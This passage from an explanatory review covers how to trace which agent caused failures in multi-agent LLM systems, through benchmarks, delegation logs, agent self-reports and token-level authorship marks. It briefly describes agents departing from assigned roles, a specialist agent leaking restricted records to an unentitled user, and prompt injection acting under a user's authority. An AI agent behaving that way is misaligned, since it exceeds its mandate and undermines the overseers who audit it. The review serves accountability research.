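Removing the inputs lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points for identifying the agent and eleven for identifying the step. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 76%" is the relative rise in step accuracy from 17% to 30%.

Inputs matter especially when roles change, because they include the instructions an agent had when it acted. In the original payment example, the input to C's first model call after the handoff would show whether C had its checker instructions by then, but not when they arrived.

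Some later studies don't use this extra information. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) discards the recorded inputs to match the format of Who&When, and RecordRoute uses only outputs and tool results. Their scores are weak evidence of what an investigator could do with the full trace.

Replay improved accuracy by three points for identifying the step at fault and by less than one point for identifying the agent. The analysing model proposed up to three suspected steps. The software then replayed the run, changed the input at the suspected step to steer the agent away from its mistake, and checked the next three steps. It stopped there because Chen and colleagues found that many jobs fail from design problems that correcting one step doesn't fix. The replay therefore tests whether the agent can avoid the mistake, not whether avoiding it would have saved the run.

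A replay can also differ from the original run if its starting point is saved incompletely. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 moments from jobs whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. With a 20% failure rate, 20 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original because the saved copy didn't include the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Five copies of the same moment always agreed, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault. Once the researchers also saved the random-number position, all 24 runs matched the original.

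### Do assembled teams make culprits harder to find?

One might expect Captain-Agent's improvised teams to be harder to investigate than Magentic-One's fixed specialists. With full traces, the scores were almost identical:

| | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent, team assembled for the task | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One, fixed specialists | 67.0% | 30.8% |

This is weak evidence that improvised roles do no harm. With only 85 and 91 runs, the true difference could be about 14 points either way, by a rough calculation. Captain-Agent also called its model less often than Magentic-One, an average of 20.5 times per run compared with 29.3, so its shorter logs may have made up for its less familiar roles.

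More importantly, assembling a team for a task is different from moving a role from one agent to another halfway through. Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for runs in which a role changed hands. Their traces already name the agent that acted at each step, and the test is to find the faulty step and agent. It doesn't require identifying who held a duty at a given time or who had assigned it.

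Some detailed results suggest that assignment errors are hard to trace. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of the failures, often by dividing the task badly or choosing the wrong agent. In Magentic-One, such mistakes tend to come early, and their effects may appear only much later. The analysis found the exact step for only 8% of errors in the first third of a Magentic-One run, compared with 52% in the last third.

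### Two rules, two culprits

Who&When and TraceElephant also define the culprit differently. Who&When uses what could be called an *earliest-fix rule*, under which the culprit is the agent that made the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. TraceElephant uses a *missed-recovery rule*, under which the culprit is the agent that made failure inevitable. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching an error, the error isn't fatal until that agent misses it, and the agent that missed it is the culprit.

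In a hypothetical run, the payment team has repaired its handoff, so C confirms its new role before B stops checking. C's standing instructions require it to compare the supplier, order number and amount with the invoice.

| Step | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Gives C the checker role in place of B |
| 2 | C | Confirms that it is now the checker |
| 3 | A | Reads invoice 131, which is for $3,600, and submits a payment of $36,000 |
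| 4 | C | Confirms that the supplier and order number match, and approves the payment |
| 5 | Payment software | Sends $36,000 |

Correcting step 3 saves the run, because A then submits the right amount. Correcting step 4 also saves it, because C then rejects the payment and A can submit it again. Both errors are decisive, so under the earliest-fix rule the earlier one counts and A is the culprit.

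Under the missed-recovery rule, the company could still recover after step 3, since C had to check the amount. It lost that chance at step 4, so C is the culprit.

Neither answer is wrong. The earliest-fix rule mainly concerns cause, while the missed-recovery rule also considers duty. A developer would want to know about both agents, and AUDITA avoids the choice by calculating a degree of responsibility for each. But because the two rules differ, scores on Who&When and TraceElephant measure success at different tasks, even if the same method produced them.

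Applying the missed-recovery rule also requires records of the agents' inputs. If C's standing instructions had told it to check only the supplier and order number, C would have done its job and A would be the culprit under both rules. An output-only log leaves out those instructions.

Chen and colleagues' formal definition doesn't quite match their explanation. Under the definition, failure is inevitable only when every feasible continuation of the run fails. Read literally, this would excuse A whenever any later agent might have noticed the extra zero, even an agent with no duty to look. Their explanation is narrower and more sensible, because they assume a rescue only from an agent explicitly responsible for one. Someone must therefore decide which agent had which duty before applying the rule.

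In the original payment example, that is the fact in dispute. If the message reached C late, no checker could have stopped the $42,000 payment, and A is the culprit under both rules. If C received the message promptly and did nothing, C missed its chance to stop the payment. Yet C could not be labeled as the culprit in either benchmark, because both assume that one agent acts at each step and label the agent that acted. C took no step between 10:02:14 and 10:02:33, so the log has no line from C in that interval for an annotator to mark.

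### Planner, executor and critic

An error is much easier to find if the team records a checkable result at every handoff. Barrak studied teams of three in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on it and a critic reviews the result. The questions were multiple choice, so Barrak could compare each agent's single-letter answer with the correct one and see whether the agent *repaired* a wrong answer from the previous stage or *harmed* a right one.

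Barrak compared two pipelines using eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on three sets of questions. In the simple pipeline, each agent passed its answer straight to the next, while in the "accountable" pipeline, software checked each output and passed it on in a consistent format. The accountable pipeline was more accurate in 17 of the 24 comparisons, less accurate in five and equal in two. The largest gain was on programming questions, where an all-Claude team's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%.

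The handoff probably doesn't account for all of that gain. Claude alone answered only 53.5% of the programming questions correctly, but as the planner in accountable teams it was wrong just 3.9% of the time, even though no other agent had yet seen its answer. Most of the improvement seems to come from how the system asked for the answer or read it. The experiment is better evidence that structured records make errors visible than that structured handoffs prevent them.

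Barrak's rule for assigning an error's origin resembles the earliest-fix rule. If the planner, executor and critic all give wrong answers, the planner is the origin, even though the critic's job was to catch the error. The critic is the origin only if it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Barrak concludes that most unrecovered failures start with the planner, but that finding depends partly on the rule used. The missed-recovery rule would assign many of those failures to the critic.

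The records also show that a bad plan often does no lasting damage. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong 213 times as planner, but the two teams it planned for gave only 84 wrong final answers between them, so at least 129 of its errors ended in a correct answer. Models' performance also varied with their role. As executor, Claude repaired the most errors, in 10.0% of cases, and harmed a correct answer in only 0.25%, but as critic it had the highest harm rate in the study, 1.9%.

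The roles in Barrak's study never change during a run, so it doesn't test reassignment. Its method could still help a team that switches checkers if every record includes the agent's role at the time. Accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as simple single-model baselines, and the median response time rose from about two seconds in light settings to between 20 and 25 in heavier ones. Many real jobs have no correct letter to compare with, so a company would need substitutes, such as automated tests for code.

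### Agents that leave their roles

An agent can also stop doing its assigned job without any handoff. Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which introduced a classification called MAST. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the researchers derived MAST's 14 types of failure from 150 traces, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST as covering more than 1,600 traces. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) lists its three groups of failures as problems with specifications, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking the work.

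One type is role disobedience, where an agent departs from its assigned role. For example, a checker might start correcting payments itself instead of blocking them. The log would still list it as the checker and show no handoff, because nobody had reassigned the role. An investigator would have to compare the agent's actions with its instructions to notice the change. TraceElephant records both. With a log of only names and outputs, an investigator could mistake an unauthorised change of role for a legitimate one.

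MAST describes what went wrong in a run but doesn't establish what caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the MAST study found verification failures even in many successful runs.

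## Why an ordinary trace cannot show under whose authority an agent acted

TraceElephant's traces identify the agent that took each step, but an investigator also needs to know on whose behalf it acted. One agent often works for several people at once. If it posts a confidential figure to a chat channel, the company has to find out whose request the agent was carrying out. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs can be insufficient to determine this, even if they contain every action and nobody has tampered with them.

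The *execution graph* links logged events by cause, as when one tool call triggers another. The *authority graph* links each delegation to the one it derives from. If a finance manager gives a planner some authority and the planner passes part of it to a checker, the graph links the second delegation to the first. The *authorisation relation* connects the two graphs by matching each event to the delegation under which the agent acted. Ordinary systems record at least part of the execution graph, but not the authorisation relation.

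The execution graph does not reliably show which delegation authorized an action. One delegation can cover actions with no causal link between them, such as several searches that an agent runs in parallel. An agent may also pass on part of its job, so a single causal chain can span several delegations.

### Six events with two explanations

Suppose Alice asks an agent to update a budget, and Bob asks the same agent to look up the status of a project. The agent works on both requests at once and uses its own account for everything. Alice and Bob are invented, but the six events are Mishra and Sharad's:

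| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A |
| 2 | Read messages in Slack | B |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B |
| 6 | Write to a file in Drive | A |

Perhaps events 1, 3 and 6 belong to Alice's request and the rest to Bob's. Or perhaps event 5, the Slack message, also belongs to Alice's request, because the agent posted it to tell her colleagues about the new budget. The log is the same in both cases. If the message leaked something, we would trace the leak to Bob's request under the first explanation and to Alice's under the second.

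Mishra and Sharad give two explanations, one that groups the events by trace and one that groups them by tool. As printed, the two groupings are identical, because the Drive events are exactly the events in trace A. This slip doesn't affect their result, since the proof works for any two different ways of dividing the events.

The proof starts with a set of events *E*, their causal links *R*<sub>causal</sub>, and their attributes, such as the time, tool and account. Assign some of the events, *S*, to one delegation and the rest to another. Then do the same with a different set, *S′*. This gives two authorisation relations, *R*<sub>auth</sub> and *R′*<sub>auth</sub>. Logging works like a function *F* that drops the authorisation relation and keeps everything else, so

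*F*(*E*, *R*<sub>causal</sub>, attributes, *R*<sub>auth</sub>) = *F*(*E*, *R*<sub>causal</sub>, attributes, *R′*<sub>auth</sub>)

Two different assignments of events to delegations produce the same log, so nobody can tell from the log alone which one was true. With six events and two delegations that each cover at least one event, there are 2<sup>6</sup> − 2 = 62 possible assignments.

This argument assumes that the logged attributes do not encode the delegation. The result then follows almost immediately, because a log can't show a fact it leaves out. Some real logs do encode the delegation. For example, if the agent used one account for Alice's request and another for Bob's, the account name would show under whose authority it acted.

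The proof also treats all 62 assignments as possible, but an investigator may have grounds to reject some. For example, the agent's prompts might show that it was answering Alice just before it posted the message. Mishra and Sharad leave prompts out because they want a method that doesn't require reading private content. Their result therefore rules out a general method based only on actions, times and causal links, but an investigator with fuller records may still be able to determine under whose authority an agent acted in a particular case.

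### Why a session number doesn't help

Attaching a session or task number to every event isn't enough to trace an agent's authority. When an agent brings in helpers on other systems, each system may start its own session, and retries can give a single delegation several session numbers. A plain number also can't show that C's authority came from the planner and the planner's from the finance manager.

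Adding a field called "delegation number" isn't enough either. If agents fill it in themselves, a faulty or dishonest agent can enter the number of someone else's request. If the field is empty, an investigator can't tell whether the agent acted without a delegation or the software failed to record one.

Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for a record that would work:

1. Every event carries the identifier of a delegation, which stays the same across sessions and retries.
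2. The record keeps authority separate from cause, so a trace can contain several delegations and a delegation can span several traces.
3. The record links each delegation to the one it came from, so that a search for everything done under the finance manager's grant also finds what B and C did.
4. All tools use the same terms for actions and resources, so that "share" means the same thing in Slack as in Drive.

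### A gateway between agents and their tools

To meet these requirements, Mishra and Sharad route agents' tool calls through a *gateway*. For each call, this program creates or checks the delegation identifier, links it to an authenticated person or service, translates the action into a standard term and writes a log entry. It marks a call that arrives without a delegation as "unbound" or "unknown" and treats any labels the agent adds as unverified.

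Each entry must contain the time, an event identifier, the delegation identifier, the person who originally granted the authority, the agent, the tool and the action. The link to a parent delegation is optional, even though the third requirement depends on it. Entries have no dedicated field for the limits of the grant, its end or the agent's role. An entry for C's first tool call could lead an investigator to the finance manager without showing that C was the checker.

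The gateway also can't record calls that go around it. Mishra and Sharad argue that these calls leave a clue, because a tool on the company's list produces no entries while a delegation is active. But an unused tool produces no entries either, so the missing entries are weak evidence of a bypass unless the job clearly required that tool.

They tested the problem in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, running three kinds of job 3,000 times each. Only 60% to 80% of events carried a trace identifier. They then tried to reconstruct the delegations in three ways: by trace, by grouping events that were close in time, and by a combination of the two. The table gives the median number of groupings that fitted the log, followed by the median share of a delegation's events that each method found:

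| Kind of job | By trace | By time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work in several tools | 1; 6% | 169; 100% | 1,543; 100% |
| Agents that start other agents | 1; 100% | 10,856; 100% | 107,718; 100% |
| Repeated attempts | 1; 4% | 130; 100% | 1,107; 100% |

These figures come from the study's results table. Its text attributes the 10,856 to grouping by trace instead.

Grouping events by trace is the most misleading method, because it gives a single answer that may omit nearly all of a delegation's events. The typical delegation was split into 35 causally separate pieces in jobs with parallel work, and into 55 in jobs with repeated attempts. In jobs where agents started other agents, each delegation produced one connected trace, which the researchers call a coincidence of their set-up. The scores of 100% show only that a method found all of a delegation's events. A method that put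 every event into one group would also score 100%, and the study doesn't report how many unrelated events each method included.

The test's design guaranteed the gateway perfect scores on both measures, because the gateway had recorded the correct delegation at the time. The test therefore shows how badly guesswork can fail, but not how well a gateway would work in a real company. The perfect scores also cover only the calls that passed through the gateway, which the simulation set at 80% of all calls.

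A smaller test with real tool calls produced about 70,000 events. The extra fields increased the average entry from 341 to 588 bytes and added at most 0.29 milliseconds of delay to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead in large deployments. They also estimate that an investigator would need one to three query steps, instead of six to fourteen, to answer a typical question about a delegation.

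### What to write down at a handoff

When a role moves, the record should show who grants it, who receives it, what it covers, when it starts and ends, and which earlier grant it rests on. Suppose the company in the original payment example had kept such a record, with a rule that each agent's role changes when its own message arrives:

| Grant | From | To | Scope | Start | End | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
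| 1 | Finance manager | Planner | Choose which agent checks payments | 09:00:00 | 17:00:00 | None |
| 2 | Planner | B | Check payments and block wrong ones | 10:00:00 | 10:02:15 | 1 |
| 3 | Planner | C | Check payments and block wrong ones | 10:02:31 | 17:00:00 | 1 |

The $42,000 went out at 10:02:26, between grants 2 and 3, when nobody held the checker role. Unlike the original log, grant 1 and the parent column show that the planner had the authority to move the role and that this authority came from the finance manager.

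At 10:00:00, the planner could not predict when grant 2 would end, so the company has to log the actual end as a separate event. Otherwise, B will appear to have been the checker all afternoon.

The scope should also state what the agent must do, because permission to block payments doesn't oblige C to look at them. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that do office work, lists both the limits of a permission and the ownership of a duty among the things a delegation should preserve, but its delegation experiments test only the limits of a permission.

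Those experiments show what can happen when the limits aren't passed on with the task. A user asked for information, and one agent passed the request to a specialist agent that had access to restricted records. Across ten language models, the user received restricted information they weren't entitled to see in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could check what the user was allowed to see, but never did. Ma and colleagues then changed the software so that the user's permissions were passed on with the request. Nothing leaked in 20 new runs, and the user still got a response each time. The second test used only one model, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

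### Credentials, attribution records and draft standards

An agent can carry proof of its authority to each service it uses. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that identifies the agent and the user and lists the permissions granted and their limits. A service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular person, and that this person allowed the action. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent, which must verify that the claim comes from the hospital.

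The credential extends OAuth 2.0, a standard people use when they let one application read data, such as their calendar, from another. Nian and colleagues point out that it covers the moment of authorisation but not everything the agent does afterwards. The credential would help establish who authorised C, but not when C received its role.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling agents while they run, attaches an *attribution tuple* to every logged action. It has six parts:

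- the chain from the original principal to the acting agent
- the agent that chose the action
- the agent that carried it out
- the tool
- the authority in force at that moment
- the rules that the system checked, with the results

The authority in force covers only what everyone in the chain is allowed to do. Suppose the finance manager may approve payments up to $100,000, the planner up to $50,000 and agent A up to $60,000. A may then pay at most $50,000 on this job. Passing a task on can reduce the limit but never raise it. The last part of the tuple would be especially useful here because it would show that nothing was compared with the invoice before A's payment went through.

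Besanson also requires an orchestrator to keep its workers' entries in full, arranged as a tree. If it replaced them with a summary such as "the agent decided to pay", an investigator might be unable to trace the payment to the person who requested it. In simulated purchasing runs, an automatic checker confirmed that every action had an attribution chain, but this doesn't test whether a chain is correct when several agents pass work to one another.

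Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework for delegation, not a format for records. Their notion of delegation includes responsibility, so it can cover C's duty to check. They also describe a weakness that a complete chain of valid grants would not reveal. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that people carry out without question once they accept an authority. If every agent in a long chain carries out instructions this way, a small misunderstanding at the start can reach the last agent unchallenged. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them.

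Standards bodies are working on how to record the chain of delegation. An existing OAuth extension has an "act" field that can name each agent in a chain. But according to *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem*, a blog post by the software vendor WorkOS, services following the extension must ignore the earlier agents when deciding whether to allow an action. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, a June draft by Liu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026), identifies two further gaps: the field doesn't record the limits set at each handoff, and the server that issues the token writes the chain without signed confirmation from the agent that delegated the task.

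The second gap matters if the planner denies having appointed C, because the token proves only that the server listed the planner in the chain.

Other work was still at an early stage in mid-2026. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, adopted the draft and has since replaced it with a new version, according to the draft's IETF page. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes combining existing methods to produce tamper-evident records and to cancel permissions along a whole delegation chain at once. Sweeney also notes that no standard defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, when, and through which chain.

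In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft project plan, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would examine how to trace an action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the authority. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey, found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain verify the link back to that person.

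### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a record preserves chains of responsibility. Each chain starts with whoever carried out the action and runs back to the original principal. An investigator follows it until the first missing link.

- *Attribution completeness* is the number of relevant actions with a fully recovered chain, divided by the number of relevant actions.
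- *Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the recovered part, counting both ends.

Take four actions from the payment example, and assume that the finance manager appointed the planner, which then gave A and C their work. The last column shows what an investigator could recover if the company added a record of the manager's grant to the planner:

| Action | Full chain | Original log | Log with the manager's grant |
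|---|---|---|---|
| A submits the payment | A, planner, manager | A | A |
| Payment software sends it | Software, A, planner, manager | Software, A | Software, A |
| Planner moves the checker role | Planner, manager | Planner | Planner, manager |
| C lists waiting payments | C, planner, manager | C, planner | C, planner, manager |
| **Completeness** | 4/4 = 1 | 0/4 = 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| **Depth** | 12/4 = 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 8/4 = 2 |

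One extra record completes two of the chains, but not the one behind the $42,000 payment. The log doesn't include who gave A its work, so the search stops at A. Completeness weights all four actions equally, so a score of 0.5 can hide that the payment's chain is still broken. A depth of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing that the full chains average 3.

Both measures also count only actions. A check that nobody carried out has no row in the table, so a record could score 1 for completeness without showing who should have carried it out. Nian and colleagues do allow for outcomes that several agents produce together, in which case an investigator would have to recover a network of influences instead of a single chain.

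Their own test system, which inspects tool calls before they run, records the immediate executor but only part of the chain behind it. They list capturing the full chain during a run as an open problem.

### Permission and cause

Even a perfect record of authority wouldn't establish who caused a loss. Under the limits above, A was allowed to pay up to $50,000, so the record would show that the $42,000 payment was permitted. Nian and colleagues make this objection to work on authenticated delegation. They say that work addresses who may act, while who caused an outcome across a chain of agents remains largely an open question.

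Mishra and Sharad accept that limit. If an agent obeyed instructions hidden in a document (an attack called *prompt injection*), their system would still list the resulting actions under the user's delegation, because the agent used the user's authority. It wouldn't determine whether the user wanted those actions or an attacker had caused them.

They answer that an investigator can at least use the record to identify which actions to examine. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches customer records, but then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. If all four actions carry the same delegation identifier, software can flag that the agent moved into new kinds of data without new approval. A person then has to find out whether the cause was an attack, a vague request or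 the agent's own mistake.

That division of work is reasonable, provided the company also keeps good evidence of cause. Mishra and Sharad's format makes the trace identifiers optional and deliberately leaves out the content of tool calls. Its entries could connect A's payment to the finance manager, but they would not include the $4,200 that A read or the $42,000 that it submitted.

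## When the full log is missing: agents' own reports and marked text

To connect the $4,200 that agent A read with the $42,000 it submitted, an investigator needs a record of what the agents read and wrote. When the agents belong to different companies, it may be impossible to combine their logs, a problem that Reid and colleagues call a "broken attribution chain". The investigator then has to rely on what passes between the companies, often the agents' own reports or the text they produced.

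### A supply chain with a planted defect

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain with six steps: certifying the raw material, manufacture, inspection, freight, delivery to a distributor and delivery to a shop. One agent handled each step and filed a report on it. The agents belonged to six different companies in a third of the runs, and to three companies or one in the rest. Arslan planted a defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document, at one of the first five steps. The agents never saw each other's reports, and the software limited what each company's agents could look up.

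Arslan had preregistered the prediction that agents told that responsibility was shared would raise the alarm less often than agents told that they were individually responsible, and that this gap would grow with the number of companies. Other agents received the same contrast in instructions about documentation, to check that any effect came from responsibility rather than from words like "shared". Two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each handled 345,600 requests, half of them in matching chains without a defect.

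The prediction failed. The estimated growth in the gap was 1.1 percentage points for the GPT agents and −1.3 for the Claude agents, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero. Telling agents they were individually responsible did make them slightly better at distinguishing defective chains from clean ones, by 3.8 points for GPT and 5.9 for Claude. But Arslan had not preregistered that comparison, and the GPT improvement depended on the most emphatic of three wordings. These results suggest that telling every agent it is personally responsible is a weak safeguard.

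### An auditor that repeats the agents' mistakes

Another language model, Qwen3-30B, then acted as auditor and tried to identify the step where the defect had entered. It worked either from the agents' reports and the initial paperwork, or from the full documentation of the same run. Earlier benchmarks had shown that full traces help more than partial ones. Arslan was more interested in the fact that reports can contain a conclusion as well as observations.

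The auditor relied heavily on those conclusions. In 95% of runs, when working from the reports, it named a step that at least one agent had suggested. This does no harm when an agent has found the true origin, but in 59.5% of the GPT runs no agent had. In those runs, the auditor found the origin 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the documents. Using the reports was therefore worse than picking one of the five steps at random, which would have been right 20% of the time. The GPT agents often made poor suggestions because they blamed the first step for almost every missing document, regardless of where the gap had arisen.

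With six companies, the GPT agents named the right step in only 6.1% of cases when the defect began at their own company, compared with 37.2% when it began elsewhere. Arslan traced the difference to the agents' position in the chain rather than to agents protecting their companies. An agent at the defective step sees the problem in its incoming material and blames an earlier step, and the same pattern appeared when one company ran the whole chain. The experiment doesn't cover agents whose owners have told them to avoid blame.

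### Deleting one clause

Each report that raised an alarm contained a clause of the form "Suspected origin: step 1". Arslan deleted that clause, left everything else unchanged and ran the auditor again:

| Agents | Had any agent named the true origin? | Correct with the clause | Correct without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
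| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

Since nothing else changed, the clause must have caused much of the damage. It didn't cause all of it, because the auditor still did better with the documents (60.3%) than with the shortened reports (45.2%).

This part of the study was exploratory, but later checks supported the gain. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, deleting a wrong suggestion improved accuracy by between 8.5 and 39.0 points. In a second simulation, of a chain of software vendors, the gains were 47.7 and 61.1 points. Deleting a correct suggestion reduced accuracy less consistently, and Arslan found no clear reduction in the software chain.

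Whether a company should remove the clause depends on how often its agents are right. Arslan gives the net effect as

Δ = P(wrong) × Δ<sub>wrong</sub> + P(correct) × Δ<sub>correct</sub>

Let *p* be the share of cases in which some agent names the true origin. With the figures for the GPT agents, the net effect in percentage points is

Δ = 41.2(1 − *p*) − 14.7*p*

If the agents are right 40% of the time, removing the clause gains 24.7 points and loses 5.9, a net improvement of 18.8. If they are right 90% of the time, it gains 4.1 and loses 13.2, a net loss of 9.1. The gain and loss are equal when the agents are right about 74% of the time.

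These values are only illustrations. The GPT agents were right in 40.5% of the runs that Arslan divided this way. The formula gives a gain of 18.6 points for those runs, but the reported overall accuracy rose by only 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%. For the Claude agents, the formula gives a gain of 0.7 points, and the reported rise was 0.3 points.

A company could estimate *p* by planting defects in test cases. It could also store observations and conclusions in separate fields, as Arslan suggests, so that an auditor can work without the conclusions.

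A false report can also lead an auditor to blame someone when nothing went wrong. Arslan ran the auditor on chains with no defect and told it that there might be none. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT runs and 62.6% of the Claude runs. When no agent had reported a problem, it accused nobody across 7,996 runs. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor relays allegations instead of checking them. But because these chains had no defect, the runs don't show whether the auditor would notice a real one that every agent had missed.

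### Reports after a handoff

No role changed hands in Arslan's experiment, so its bearing on reassigned roles is a matter of inference. Suppose the agents in the original payment example had filed these reports:

| Agent | Observations | Suspected origin |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read invoice 118 and submitted the payment | None |
| B | Stopped checking when the planner told it to | None |
| C | Found no payments waiting. Payment 118 had already gone out for ten times the invoice amount | The checking step |

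An auditor like Arslan's would probably blame the checking step. That would draw attention away from A's error. It also wouldn't identify an agent, because B and C both held the checker role that morning, and for sixteen seconds neither was checking. In Arslan's chain, by contrast, naming the step was enough to identify the agent.

Deleting C's conclusion might send the auditor back to the invoice, but it wouldn't reveal the gap between B and C. To show that gap, each agent would have to report when it started and stopped holding the role and who told it to, and the auditor would still have to trust those reports.

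Reassignment could also make a company's estimate of *p* unreliable. An agent that takes over halfway through a job has usually seen less of it than the agent it replaced, so it may guess the origin of a fault less accurately than the agents in the company's tests did.

### Marking each agent's text

Sometimes even the reports are missing and only the finished text is left. *Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues) gives the example of an agent's output that somebody forwards into a ticketing system, which strips out the record of how the agents produced it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with that paper, proposes *Implicit Execution Tracing* (IET), which puts evidence of authorship into the wording.

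A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. IET changes these scores slightly, using a secret key that belongs to the agent:

1. The key and the preceding token determine a way of shuffling the vocabulary.
2. The key also determines a fixed pattern of numbers, some positive and some negative. The software adds a weak version of this pattern to the shuffled scores.
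3. The software reverses the shuffle, and the model chooses its next token from the adjusted scores.

The agent uses certain tokens a little more often than it otherwise would, and the favoured tokens change from word to word. This marking did not significantly affect accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems.

An auditor with a register of all the keys can look for these preferences. For each agent *a* and each token *j*, the auditor repeats the shuffle and finds the value *x<sub>j</sub>*(*a*) that the agent's pattern gives to that token. The agent's score for the passage starting at token *t* is the average over the next *w* tokens:

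*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × Σ *x<sub>j</sub>*(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

The true author tends to have a positive average, while everyone else's is close to zero. The researchers mostly used windows of 64 tokens. In an invented example, three agents might get these scores on a short memo:

| Tokens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 0.02 | **0.21** | −0.01 |
| 65–128 | −0.03 | **0.18** | 0.04 |
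| 129–192 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.23** |

The auditor would conclude that B wrote the first two thirds and C wrote the rest. The software locates the boundary more precisely by using overlapping windows and looking for a lasting change in the top agent's lead over the runner-up.

### How well the marks work

Nian and colleagues tested IET on conversations among four to six agents, and it assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had to judge from unmarked text, assigned less than a third correctly. A fairer comparison is a statistical method that matches text to a prototype of each agent and needs no marks. It assigned between 72.9% and 76.6% correctly, so the marks improved accuracy by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points.

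The researchers then returned to the failed runs in Who&When and replaced every agent's name with "Agent". A language model tried to name the agent at fault, with and without the identities that IET had recovered:

| Search method | Names present, no marks | Names removed, no marks | Names removed, marks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step-by-step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
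| Binary search | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

The scores in the middle column are near zero because the model no longer had any names to choose from, so the paper is too generous in presenting the improvement as usable attribution. In the original Who&When test, a random choice among the named agents was right 20.6% of the time, though over a somewhat different mix of runs. IET is fairly good at recovering who wrote what, but this experiment gives little reason to use that information to decide who was at fault.

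Ordinary editing weakens the marks only gradually. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by about 5%, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. These results don't cover deliberate attacks, because the researchers assume that every agent uses its own key honestly. Anyone who can check such a mark also holds the key needed to fake it, which isn't true of digital signatures.

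The software must also be able to adjust the model's scores for possible next words as the model writes, so a company that rents its model would generally need the provider's help. A checker's reply may be just the word "approved", which is far too short to carry a reliable mark.

### What a handoff does to a mark

IET assigns keys to agents, not roles, and its tests didn't cover role reassignment, so what follows is inferred from how the method works. If B starts a memo as checker and C finishes it, the marks should show a change of author. They wouldn't show that the checker role had moved, since C might only have added a comment. If B becomes the planner and keeps writing, the marks wouldn't change.

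Marks also don't show why a role changed or who ordered it. IET recovers the order of the agents' passages in the final text, which may differ from the order in which the agents wrote them. It doesn't recover messages between agents, so the planner's instruction to C would be missing unless someone had copied it into the text. The marks contain no clock times, and they wouldn't show the sixteen seconds without a checker, because no one wrote anything as checker then.

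A company could issue a new key whenever an agent takes on a role, so that the marks identify both the agent and the role. B, for example, would have one key as checker and another as planner. The larger register may not matter much, because accuracy fell by only 0.3 points when the researchers tripled the number of registered keys from four to twelve. Somebody would still have to record who issued each key, when and on whose authority, and that record would answer most of the assignment question without any marks.

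### Marks in sequences of actions

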